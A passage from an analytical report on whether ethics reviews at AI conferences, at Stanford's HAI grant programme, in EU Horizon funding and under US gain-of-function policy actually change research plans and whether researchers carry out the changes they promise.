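Even if the 17% figure were exactly right, it would not measure the effect of ethics review, because Nishi and colleagues did not compare flagged papers with unflagged ones. If 10% of research groups without a flag also removed identifiers or added a safety test between versions, flags would account for seven of the 17 percentage points. A later venue might also have required proof of ethics approval regardless of the ICLR review.

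We also don't know how often authors act on technical criticism after a rejection. If they ignore most of it too, the problem is with peer review in general rather than with how it handles ethics. Whether a paper is flagged depends so much on which reviewer it happens to get that ICLR's archive should contain many unflagged papers with much the same problems as the flagged ones. Somebody could follow both groups and compare them.

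Authors may have responded better than these counts suggest. If 35% of ICLR's flags were baseless, as at NeurIPS in 2021, only about 288 of the 446 traced papers had a real problem, and 76 changes would amount to 26% of those. If ICLR's reviewers mostly asked for more discussion, as the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS did, many of the 153 groups that changed only their framing had done what the reviewer wanted.

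The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted. A conference has the most influence over accepted papers, because it can withhold publication until the authors comply.

### Why researchers who care seldom act

Authors who ignore an ethics flag may still care about the harm. In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, from doctoral students to full professors. All 20 thought researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. They did so when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong.

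Many researchers didn't know how to begin and had no method for foreseeing consequences. None mentioned using the existing brainstorming tools. They were also under pressure to publish quickly. Several assumed that research with good aims was unlikely to do much harm, or that a prototype would never reach enough people to matter. Some relied on their IRB to catch problems outside its remit.

Yet 13 of the 18 scientists who described an unintended consequence of their own work said it had affected later decisions, including three who had ended a project or dropped an idea. One switched topics after reading comments about a research video on Reddit. Another's adviser turned down an idea at the start of the PhD because it could be misused. Users' complaints are more vivid, and an adviser's veto more final, than a box ticked by an anonymous reviewer.

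Do and colleagues relied on self-reports, and they chose researchers whose work could reach the public, so their findings may not hold for theorists. The interviews can be read as evidence both for and against mandates. Several interviewees called impact statements superficial, and one observed that they make researchers think about consequences while writing up a study rather than while designing it. But without a requirement, most interviewees would apparently have thought about consequences even less.

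### What carries over to funders

The 17% figure is a poor predictor for grants, because conference reviewers object late and lose all influence if the conference rejects the paper. A funder can object before the work starts and controls the money afterwards.

The concessions that later disappeared are more relevant to funders, because a grant applicant who offers a safeguard to win over a reviewer has the same reason to drop it after the decision, unless the funder writes it into the award and later checks on it. Declined applicants can also take an unchanged proposal to another funder. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can reconsider the concern. Funders could ask applicants for the same information, but they would struggle to detect omissions unless they shared records with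 each other.

Funders would also need better reviewers than conferences can usually find. If two panels would flag largely different proposals, applicants will blame an objection on bad luck. And if reviewers ask only for more discussion, applicants will add it rather than change their research.

None of this helps if the funder wants the risky result. Do and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The researcher had come to terms with it because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

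## What happens when a grant is not paid until risks are reviewed?

Since 2020, Stanford University has required some AI researchers to complete an ethics review before they receive their grants. The European Union runs a similar process for thousands of projects and can write its experts' demands into the grant contract. There is reasonable evidence that these reviews change some research plans, but almost none on whether researchers carry out the changes.

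### How the Stanford review works

The idea for the Ethics and Society Review came out of a rejected grant application. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls an email about the limits of IRBs from Debra Satz, a philosopher who had applied with him. Bernstein, Satz and several colleagues then designed the review, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) agreed to make it a condition of funding in two competitions, one for a few large grants and one for many small seed grants.

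Applicants submit a statement of about a page with their proposal. They first describe the risks to society, to particular groups within it, and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and turn these into design decisions for their own project. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a healthcare algorithm that might be biased against Black patients. The principle could be that researchers should audit all such algorithms for under-represented groups, and the design decision would be to collect the data for that audit.

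Bernstein and colleagues added the second part because early applicants would name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. Applicants will sometimes be right, but this gave the panel little to assess. An applicant who has to describe a safeguard can't just call the risk unlikely, although a shrewd one might still choose to write about risks that are easy to fix.

HAI carries out its merit review first and sends the panel only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from roughly the same field as the project and one from a different field. Panellists are mostly professors, from departments as varied as anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy. Each panellist writes comments and scores their level of concern from 1 to 5. The panel uses the scores to decide which projects to discuss together and which researchers must reply. Researchers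 see the comments but not the scores. The first comments are anonymous, so panellists can criticise a colleague's project without damaging their relationship.

Some researchers learn straight away that the panel will recommend their project. The others have to respond in writing. The panellists read the response, and the chairs may then ask for another round or a meeting. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange takes one to two weeks, and the written replies become addenda to the original statement. HAI releases the money once the panel has made its recommendation. If the panel and the researchers can't agree, HAI's leaders make the final decision, according to the instructions in Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*.

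### What researchers promised

One of the first large proposals came from six professors of computer science, education and psychology, who wanted to build AI tutors and test them online and in schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to justify replacing teachers. The researchers had written that they would design the tools to "force-multiply teachers", and the panel asked how the design would do that. It also asked whether the data would include pupils from varied backgrounds.

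The last question was what the system would learn. If the team rewarded it for keeping pupils engaged over the long term, the easiest way to earn the reward might be to concentrate on pupils who were likely to stay anyway. It would then neglect those who drop out most often, many of them from poorer families.

The team replied that it would design the tutor for use with a teacher in the room. A member who specialised in inclusive education would lead the work on representation, and the team would test how well the tutor worked for different groups. It also promised to consult experts in educational equity throughout the project. The panel accepted these commitments.

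Some of these promises would be easier to check than others. An outsider could examine the finished tutor and ask for the test results, but "consulting experts" could mean anything from redesigning the tutor to having one informal conversation. The promise about teachers also seems to have a drawback. The researchers' original statement allowed for fully autonomous teaching where no human was available, and a tutor designed around a teacher may be less useful to pupils who don't have one.

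On the five-level scale, designing for a teacher and testing across groups would both be method changes. But we can't tell how much of this was new. The specialist was already on the team, and the researchers said that working out what the system should learn had been a goal from the start.

The panel got less from a seed project on sensing stress at work. The researchers recognised that oppressive employers could use the technology to monitor their staff, but promised only to take privacy and users' control seriously. This was boilerplate, so the panel asked for specific design features. After meeting one of the chairs, the researchers wrote mainly about how they would protect data. They also committed to explaining the design's privacy features, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel considered this enough for the level of risk. The features may have been good,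 but an employer could build the same sensor without them. The new promise was a framing change, because it was about what the researchers would write.

A third group wanted to train models on remote-sensing data for sustainability research. It acknowledged that authoritarian states might use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such states already had the resources to build their own, and promised to work only on sustainability. The panellists objected that naming a misuse does nothing to prevent it, but they approved the project without asking for a reply. So even with the second part in place, applicants could play down a risk and still get funded.

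### The first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten (29%) of the seed projects, three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41. Bernstein and colleagues consider refusal a last resort, so supporting every proposal doesn't mean that the panel approved them automatically. But at least one panellist had wanted to veto several projects.

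In 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panellists raised at least one issue that the researchers had missed. One issue that would matter to the forum group was the use of public data, such as Twitter posts, without the knowledge of the people who wrote it. Panellists raised this in two projects, but none of the 35 applicants mentioned it in their statements.

Panellists were less good at suggesting what to do. They offered specific ways to reduce a risk in only six projects and proposed a possible collaborator in two. In interviews, some researchers complained that the comments didn't make clear how serious each issue was or whether they had dealt with it adequately.

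Researchers could also receive a grant without responding to every issue the panel raised. The panel passed 25 seed projects at once, and for 18 of them it raised an issue that the researchers hadn't mentioned, without requiring an answer. Those 18 were about half of all the seed projects. The projects passed at once were the ones that worried the panel least, and many of the issues may have been minor.

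### How many projects changed?

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers afterwards, and 58% felt the review had influenced the design of their project. The published version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. All the respondents said they would submit future projects to the review.

The 58% comes from a survey that Bernstein and colleagues sent only to the 35 seed projects among the 41 proposals. It left out the six large projects, where the panel had pressed hardest. The survey received 26 replies from 23 projects, and 15 of the 26 agreed that the review had influenced their design, five of them only "somewhat".

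| How one counts the answers | Share influenced |
|---|---|
| All 26 replies, as published | 58% |
| Treating "somewhat agree" as a no | 38% |
| Adding a no for each of the 12 projects that didn't reply | 39% |
| Both | 26% |

Counting projects instead of people makes little difference. The 15 who agreed came from 12 to 15 of the 35 projects, or 34% to 43%. The 39% figure is deliberately low because it counts everyone who ignored the survey as a no, and it is unlikely that all of them would have answered that way. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation in a small sample, but not for the possibility that people who liked the review were more willing to answer a survey about it.

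The interviews show more clearly what "influenced" meant. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change. One had changed how the team worked with local experts, and another had revised the project's approach to privacy and misuse. The most dramatic case was an engineer studying buildings and well-being. Bernstein and colleagues report that the engineer's guiding question changed to one about privacy, but the engineer said the team "might flip our whole research approach" and had no answers yet.

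Six others expected the review to shape their projects but were too early in their work to say how. Five reported no change. The last said the panel's comments might have made a difference, but they concerned data the team had already collected. So even a review at the funding stage can come too late, because researchers often apply for money to continue work they have already begun. If only the four concrete cases count, and nobody outside the interviews changed anything, the share of seed projects that changed falls to about 11%.

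The 58% is not directly comparable with the 17% of traced papers in which Nishi and colleagues found a real change after an ethics flag. Nishi and colleagues compared two versions of each paper, whereas Bernstein and colleagues asked people for their opinion of a plan. Bernstein and colleagues' interviews ended in February 2021, when much of the research had barely started.

People may also overstate a review's influence when the people asking are the ones who run it. To guard against this, Bernstein and colleagues used interviewers who were not on the faculty of the review or the funding programme, and kept the raw data from a co-author who, as a dean, had authority over some of the researchers. Interviewees also knew that their names would not be published. But they were told that a report would go to HAI's executive committee, and most of them would presumably want to apply to HAI again.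 For the same reason, the finding that 100% would use the review again tells us little. About eight of the 26 said they would do so only if HAI required it, and refusing would have meant giving up the chance of a grant.

Nobody had measured what the researchers thought or did before the review, so we don't know what they would have changed without it. About four in five had discussed ethics with someone in the month before the survey. A few had even applied to HAI because of the review, which makes the group friendlier to the review than researchers in general. But nearly all the interviewees were new to structured ethics review outside this process, and only three mentioned dealing with ethical issues beyond an IRB's remit. So even researchers who cared about ethics had something to learn from the panel.

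In the survey, four of the six people whom the panel had asked for a response said the review had influenced their design, compared with 11 of the 20 others. This comparison doesn't help much, because if one of the four had answered differently, the first group would have had the lower share.

I think the review probably did change some plans, mainly because several researchers described particular changes and how they came about. One engineer said that because the panel would read the statement, the team sat down for two hours to think of ways its technology could be misused, so as not to be embarrassed. Most of the NeurIPS authors surveyed in 2020 spent less time than that. The review could have changed plans for anywhere from a tenth of the projects to well over half.

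### The record after five years

In a letter answering an NSF consultation, Stanford HAI (2024) reports that the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million. Bias was the most common risk, found in 80% of projects, followed by deliberate misuse (61%), worsening inequality (60%) and loss of privacy (45%). Misuse seems to have become a more frequent concern. In the first year, 10 of 35 seed applicants raised it and panellists added it in eight projects, so it came up in at most 51% of them. The projects may have become more dangerous, or applicants may have got better at spotting misuse after Stanford began listing it in the instructions.

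The letter also describes a case that went further than any from the first year. A team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While reading the examples in the instructions, the researchers realised somebody could use it to find and make poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor who used it. The panel encouraged stronger measures, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They voluntarily returned to the panel, and the review's staff began to develop a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine.

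This is the best evidence that the review can have effects that outlast the grant application. It also shows that examples can help an author find a risk, as NeurIPS authors had hoped. But the review's organisers chose the case to persuade NSF, and they don't say how the team eventually released its tool or whether it monitored the users.

Researchers can also copy promises from examples. Stanford's later instructions list sample commitments for each common risk. For surveillance, one suggestion is to use the "bully pulpit" of Stanford researchers to argue for privacy in papers and talks, which is essentially what the stress-sensing team had offered. One person interviewed in the first year had already worried that the statements would become "template-y".

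The letter gives no figures on whether researchers kept their commitments, and nobody else appears to have checked. In 2021, Bernstein and colleagues planned to follow up by having researchers report on their ethics statement in the grant's annual report, and by asking whether the project had changed in ways that needed more discussion. In 2024, Stanford HAI described how staff code every proposal by its risks and proposed safeguards, but reported no results from any follow-up.

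Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, the call for its latest competition, still requires the review. HAI expects to make about 25 one-year awards of up to $75,000 each, and asks for a final report within 30 days of the project's end. It says the report should cover findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not list the ethics commitments.

At least two people read every statement before HAI releases the money, so a researcher who submits boilerplate has a fair chance of getting caught. After that, there is almost no chance that anyone will notice a broken promise. The earlier model of the author's choice therefore suggests that researchers will make good promises but have little reason beyond conscience to keep them. The forum group might promise to measure how often its model repeats real posts, receive its $75,000, run out of time, and file an honest final report that doesn't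 mention the test.

The 2026 call could also make applicants less candid about risks, because HAI lists the review's recommendations among its selection criteria. This may just describe the existing procedure, but an applicant could reasonably conclude that they might lose the grant if they admit a serious risk.

### Requirements in a European contract

The EU's process starts with a longer form. Applicants answer yes-or-no questions in nine categories, including personal data and AI, and on the potential misuse of their results, according to the University of Ljubljana. If they answer yes to any question, they have to explain how they will deal with the issue. Two experts usually do the screening, according to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022). Serious or complex cases need at least four, according to *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, a Commission presentation (Fernandez-Ranada,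 2026).

The forum project would probably be one of those cases. Fernandez-Ranada's examples of serious or complex issues include intrusive data processing, such as web-crawling, and he advises researchers who use social media to establish whether the data are really public. If the experts required the group to test how often its model repeats real posts, skipping the test would breach the article of the EU's model grant agreement that Karatzas (2022) cites, whereas at Stanford it would only have been a change of plans.

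The European Commission reserves its later ethics checks and reviews for projects with serious or complex issues. Its *Introduction to the Ethics Appraisal Process* describes them as a way to assist researchers and, if necessary, prevent or correct problems. The experts can also require a project to appoint an independent ethics adviser or board.

The best data come from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) analyses 8,482 proposals that the EU had shortlisted in two of its most competitive schemes. Ethics experts attached conditions to 4,936 of them (58%). In those proposals, the applicants had identified about 8,000 ethics issues and the experts about 18,300. The gap was widest in the physical sciences and engineering, where the experts identified more than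 three times as many issues as the applicants.

Buljan and colleagues treat the experts' judgement as the gold standard, which is generous because ethics reviewers at NeurIPS often disagreed with one another. Some of the gap between applicants and experts also concerned paperwork. Applicants were worst at spotting issues involving countries outside the EU and health and safety, which often require legal documents. But they also tended to overlook military use and misuse. The number of issues per proposal stayed about the same from year to year, so applicants showed no sign of learning to anticipate the experts.

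The experts wrote about 31,700 requirements for these proposals, or more than six each. They called for an ethics check in only 369 projects, about 7% of those with conditions. The other projects still had to submit the documents the experts had asked for, but a consent form or an approval letter proves only that somebody obtained it. Buljan and colleagues used anonymised records of the review and had no data on what the researchers did afterwards.

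### Far fewer conditions

The EU has since set ethics conditions less often. In its 2025 interim evaluation of Horizon Europe, the programme that followed Horizon 2020, the European Commission counted 14,969 funded projects that had completed an ethics assessment. The experts had set conditions for 1,406 of them (9.4%), compared with 55% of proposals under Horizon 2020.

The fall came from a change in the Commission's procedure, meant to spare most applicants work, and not from safer research. Fernandez-Ranada explains that under the new rules, experts who find an ordinary issue flag it and leave the researchers to handle it under national and European law. They write specific requirements only if the project goes on to a full assessment. The Commission presents the fall as a simplification for 46% of proposals, assuming that projects are as ethically complex as before.

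If many of the old requirements just asked for documents that a university would have demanded anyway, little was lost. The change may even have helped, by letting experts concentrate on the hard cases. But the Commission can't show this. It concedes that it is impossible to assess the quality of the appraisals because "they are not monitored". It also says it has not heard of any increase in relevant incidents, but this is weak evidence because it does not look for them systematically. More than 60% of the researchers surveyed had an at least moderately positive experience of the new self-assessment, but that may only be because it took less time.

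The cut also shows how hard it is to review proposals carefully on a large scale. Stanford assigned two readers to each proposal, which meant 82 readings in the first year. At the same rate, the projects in the Commission's count would require about 30,000. Bernstein and colleagues thought staff or junior researchers could halve the panel's load by filtering out low-risk proposals first, which is roughly what the EU now does.

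### When the review becomes a form

The people who run Stanford's review worry about this too. In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) write that the key challenge is expanding such reviews without turning them into a compliance exercise or a "perfunctory" checklist. They suggest giving researchers extra money for expensive safeguards and considering ethical conduct in promotion decisions. In the earlier model, the money would lower the cost of making a change, and the promotion criterion would still give researchers a reason to make one after the grant application is over.

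Two of the first-year interviewees had opposite experiences with the panel. One was on a team studying sea levels, and the panel had asked the team how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The team explained that living close to an ice sheet doesn't mean that the sea will rise more there, and the panel accepted the answer. The interviewee was relieved to be dealing with people and not with a form that needed "some sort of answer". The other, an engineer on a different project, felt after several rounds that the questions were "busy work" that would never change the design, and the panel seemed to want a response for its own sake.

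A larger system will tend to produce more of the second experience, because officials who handle thousands of projects need answers they can file and compare. The EU's binding requirements are an advantage over Stanford's unchecked promises, but researchers can satisfy many of the EU's requirements with a document. Stanford's panel can argue with a team about the design of its tutor, but it has no routine way to find out what the team built.

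Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that for some researchers ethics review has become a "tick box" exercise to complete before the research begins. They propose adding a review that looks back at how the research went. For the forum project, that would mean asking the group after its grant ended whether it had deleted the names, whether the model still repeated people's posts, and who now had the weights. Stanford could put those questions in the final report it already collects.

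## What does the oversight of dangerous biology show?

Stanford's ethics panel can hold up a grant, but it supported every proposal it reviewed in its first year. US funders of biology have gone further. Since 2012 they have required risk assessments for some research that could cause mass harm, and they have twice stopped funding a whole class of experiments. They have published few figures on the results.

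### From a list of pathogens to a ban

Most of the debate concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists change an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. A small part of this research could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), scientists do such work partly to predict changes that may occur in nature. However, an altered pathogen could escape from a laboratory, or someone could release it on purpose.

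The rules grew out of a dispute over bird flu. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that researchers working on the virus then voluntarily halted their experiments until early 2013. Meanwhile the government wrote its first policy on dual-use research, which has good aims but could also help somebody cause serious harm. The 2012 policy required funding agencies to search their own grants for risky experiments on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A second policy, in 2014, required researchers to start the review themselves by telling their institution if they used a listed agent. A committee there then decided whether the work was of concern and drew up a plan to reduce the risk.

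In 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found smallpox virus in an unsecured cold room. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes both lapses. That autumn, the government paused funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful.

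The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Funding agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had to refer relevant proposals to the department. A group within the department weighed the risks and benefits and advised the agency, which was free to reject the advice.

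In 2024 the White House merged the dual-use and pandemic rules into one policy that would require special review for more studies, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the new rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to write a replacement, which they issued in July 2026.

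| Rule | Who identifies the risk | Who reviews it | What officials can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 dual-use policy | Funding agencies | The same agencies | Grants for listed experiments on 15 agents |
| 2014 dual-use policy | Researchers using a listed agent | A committee at the institution, then the agency | Funding for institutions that don't comply |
| 2014–2017 pause | Funding agencies | The agencies, which could grant exceptions | Work to enhance three kinds of virus |
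| 2017 framework | Funding agencies | An HHS group, which only advised | A proposal, before funding |
| 2024 policy | Researchers, checked by their institution and the agency | The institution and agency, plus the department for the riskiest work | Proposals and current grants |
| 2025 order | NIH staff and grant holders | NIH's leaders | Current grants and new applications |
| 2026 policy | Researchers, in a written attestation | A local committee, then one national board | All federal funding for banned research |

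### What is in force in late 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces all the earlier dual-use and pandemic policies. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that either seeks one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent easier to spread, or has a substantial risk of achieving one. The ban covers any biological agent, not just those on a list. An agency may fund research that merely has the potential to produce such an outcome once a national board has confirmed that the research falls outside the ban.

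Before applying for money, the lead scientist must attest in writing whether the project belongs in either category, and the institution must certify the answer. If the scientist thinks the project might belong, a local committee of at least five experts helps do an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the project, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The board then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. NSF's draft grant rules already adopt the new terms.

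The ban does not cover computer-only research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list. A team that designs a new agent in software comes under the policy when it proposes to make the agent. The White House plans to convene officials to monitor how AI affects this boundary.

Most of this system was apparently not running by late November 2026. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the board. The policy gave two deadlines for issuing guidance, 17 November in one part and January in another. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that officials flagged in 2025 stay paused until agencies have issued the guidance and set up the board. Researchers on those projects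 therefore face a ban and have no way yet to show that it doesn't apply to them.

### How many projects the rules have reached

The first pause initially halted 21 projects, but by the time it ended, NIH had made exceptions that let ten of them continue, according to the New York Times.

HHS reviewed even fewer projects under the 2017 framework. By January 2023 it had reviewed three proposals, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. GAO examined two awards that had gone through this review and involved making a pathogen more transmissible, so at least two of the three projects were funded. How much the researchers changed their projects to get the funding is not public.

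There seems to be no good public count of how many projects researchers referred under the dual-use policies, or how many they altered. In 2026 GAO found that HHS tells other federal bodies how many projects involve certain high-risk pathogens and what researchers are doing to reduce the risks, but doesn't report this more widely. The government may therefore already have some of the information needed to judge whether risk plans change experiments. GAO recommended that HHS publish more, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

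The 2025 order had the largest visible effect. By that July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on the disease. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. In September 2026, the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects were still on hold.

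Those figures count projects that might fit a definition, whether or not experts considered them dangerous. In a statement reposted as OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that staff at its infectious-disease institute had listed possible cases and then removed those they judged not to qualify. Memoli told them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group, citing the Washington Post, adds that this put nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies back on the list after NIH reviewers had deemed them safe. The group strongly opposed the suspensions, but NIH also describes Memoli overruling the specialists.

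### Why were there so few referrals?

Three referrals in about five years is very few for a country that funds so much research on infectious disease. Hardly any of this research may be dangerous enough to need a special review. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, said that only a small subset of gain-of-function research deserved extra oversight. Few laboratories have the equipment or the interest to enhance a potential pandemic virus.

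A low count would then be good news, but the count also depends heavily on how officials define the risk. Under the 2017 framework, a pathogen had to be both likely to spread widely and likely to cause serious illness or death. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that the board had proposed reviewing research on more than just pathogens with high fatality rates. They pointed out that Covid devastated the world even though it kills a small share of the people it infects.

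HHS also excluded pathogens found in nature from departmental review, however dangerous they were, unless researchers enhanced them. One grant that GAO looked at was for studying potential pandemic pathogens without enhancing them, so it didn't need this review.

Even for enhanced pathogens, agencies had to refer research only if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use them, and HHS never defined the phrase. One official might refer a proposal with a 1% chance of producing such a pathogen, while another might ignore anything below 20%. In 2023 GAO recommended a standard, but HHS had not adopted one by December 2025. The 2026 policy comes closer to a standard by saying that research has "the potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". That excludes far-fetched possibilities, but experts can still disagree about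 what is trivial.

Narrow coverage is sometimes deliberate. A separate law regulates anyone who possesses certain listed pathogens, and HHS officials told GAO that adding a new virus such as SARS-CoV-2 to the list would burden the clinics that diagnose and treat infections. In an emergency, HHS can waive the reporting and inspection rules for only 60 days.

Agency staff made the referrals under the 2017 framework, so any silence from applicants about risks probably explains little of the low count. In draft findings summarised in Ripon Advance's *McMorris Rodgers*, the biosecurity board complained that the policy gave researchers and their institutions too small a part in identifying risky work. Applicants could still have influenced the outcome by describing an experiment blandly. But agency staff had their own reasons not to refer a proposal, since they were already considering it for funding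 and a referral meant delay. GAO regards independence from the people being overseen as a key element of effective oversight, and a funder that decides which of its own projects need outside review is not very independent.

The 2025 suspensions help to separate these explanations. Officials went from three referrals to more than 40 suspended awards. The comparison is rough, since the referrals were proposals counted over several years and the suspended awards were grants already running. But laboratories can't have become ten times more dangerous in two years, so changes in the definition and how strictly officials applied it almost certainly explain most of the increase. The old definition may have been too narrow, or the new one may be too broad, as the specialists at NIH evidently thought.

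Nobody has properly tested whether scientists report their own dangerous research. In June 2025 NIH required grant holders to look for any such research that it had missed and report it by the end of the month, and said it would not accept requests for exceptions (NIH, 2025). Scientists could expect to lose the funding for a project they reported, but could continue a borderline one if they decided it didn't qualify. NIH doesn't seem to have published how many grant holders reported any.

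The 2026 policy has a similar problem. A scientist who answers "yes" on the attestation faces two risk assessments, a review of up to about three months and a possible ban on the project, while one who answers "no" can apply as usual. The national board may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. At that rate, a scientist who gave one negative answer a year would have a 76% chance of at least one audit in five years. But the board may audit far fewer, and an auditor may see only the scientist's own description of the work. In the earlier model of the author's choice, the loss from getting caught is now very large, but the chance of getting caught may still be small.

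These audits could still show whether scientists are reporting risks. If the board picked negative answers at random and had independent experts reassess them, the share the experts overturned would be an estimate of how much risky research goes unreported. The policy requires the board to publish its recommendations every year, but not its audit results.

### Delay, cost and the case for oversight

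Scientists' main complaint about the 2026 policy is that they can't tell what it covers. ASPR, the HHS preparedness agency, promises "a single, clear standard" in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Yet the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told Science that officials could implement the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). His doubts carry particular weight because he has called for tighter rules for more than a decade and, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), gave the 2024 policy an A minus.

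Part of the difficulty is how the ban is defined. A project counts as dangerous if it could seriously harm society, but a footnote requires officials to weigh that harm against possible benefits such as new medicines. Scientists therefore have to predict how officials will weigh the two before they know whether their research can legally be funded. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research, 虎嗅网 reports.

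Institutions can add to the delay. EBRC (2023), a consortium of engineering biologists, warned that universities given more responsibility for review might shut down areas of research they lacked the capacity to assess. It also said that local committees could be quicker than federal ones, and that researchers who have to look for risks might think harder about safety while designing their experiments. These were predictions about proposed rules, and nobody seems to have tested them since.

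The best measurement of how such rules burden research comes from older laws. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress restricted who could handle certain pathogens and required laboratories to register, have their staff screened and accept inspections. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) compared the scientific literature on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after the laws, with a less tightly regulated bacterium as a control.

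They found that after 2002, scientists published more papers per year, and more authors and organisations took part. But authors also came and went faster than in the control field, and the research became much less efficient, with US funding per paper rising roughly two- to fivefold.

These results weigh against the fear that security laws would drive most scientists out of the field. They don't show how much of the extra cost came from the rules, because the government was also spending far more on biodefence. If funding rises fivefold and the number of papers doubles, each paper costs two and a half times as much. That could happen even if the rules cost nothing, because much of the new money may pay for buildings and for training newcomers. Comparison with the control bacterium can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the funding unless the control's funding grew in the same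 way. The laws also apply to everyone who holds the pathogens and carry inspections and criminal penalties, so the study measures a much heavier burden than writing a risk statement.

Supporters of oversight argue that even a small chance of a pandemic justifies considerable inconvenience. Proponents of the 2024 policy considered the existing restrictions "insufficient to ensure safety and security", according to an article from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. In a 2026 review, GAO found broad consensus that the riskiest gain-of-function research can threaten safety and security, but no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. In 2023, GAO had credited this type of research with helping to produce influenza vaccines. Of the 11 publications GAO judged relevant in its 2026 literature search, only two were research articles and seven were commentaries.

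Both sides can produce an alarming figure. In an invented example, a project with a one-in-100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people has an expected death toll of 100. Tuberculosis actually kills about 1.3 million people a year, so if a pause delays by one year a discovery that would have prevented 0.1% of those deaths, 1,300 more people die. Changing either probability by a factor of 20 can reverse the comparison. Nobody knows these probabilities well, which makes case-by-case assessment more attractive than either banning a broad category or leaving it alone.

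The tuberculosis suspensions are the strongest example of the kinds of research a broad category can stop. Treatment Action Group reports that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium resists drugs, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken it. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says he would rather the government paid for safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting useful research. Safer facilities and training would reduce accidents but do less to stop someone from misusing published results.

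### The document and the money

The two pauses stopped projects by cutting off their funding, without requiring scientists to write anything. On the five-level scale, this belongs with changes in the choice of project, except that the researchers didn't make the choice and may go back to the same experiments when funding resumes. Treatment Action Group expected the 2025 suspensions to lead to job losses, which make it harder for a laboratory to restart its work.

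The effect of the documents is much harder to see. Scientists have written plans to reduce the risks of dual-use research since at least 2014, and some of these plans must have changed an experiment, a security procedure or the way results were published. But no public records compare the original proposals with the approved plans and the finished research, so nobody can tell how often this happened. It is also unclear how much the plans would have achieved by themselves, because the scientists who wrote them always knew that the government could withhold their grants.

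The bird flu researchers' voluntary halt shows that scientists will sometimes stop work without a form or a funding ban. However, they were a small community under intense public criticism, and they could see that the government was writing new rules. Thousands of scientists working on less famous problems probably would not show the same restraint.

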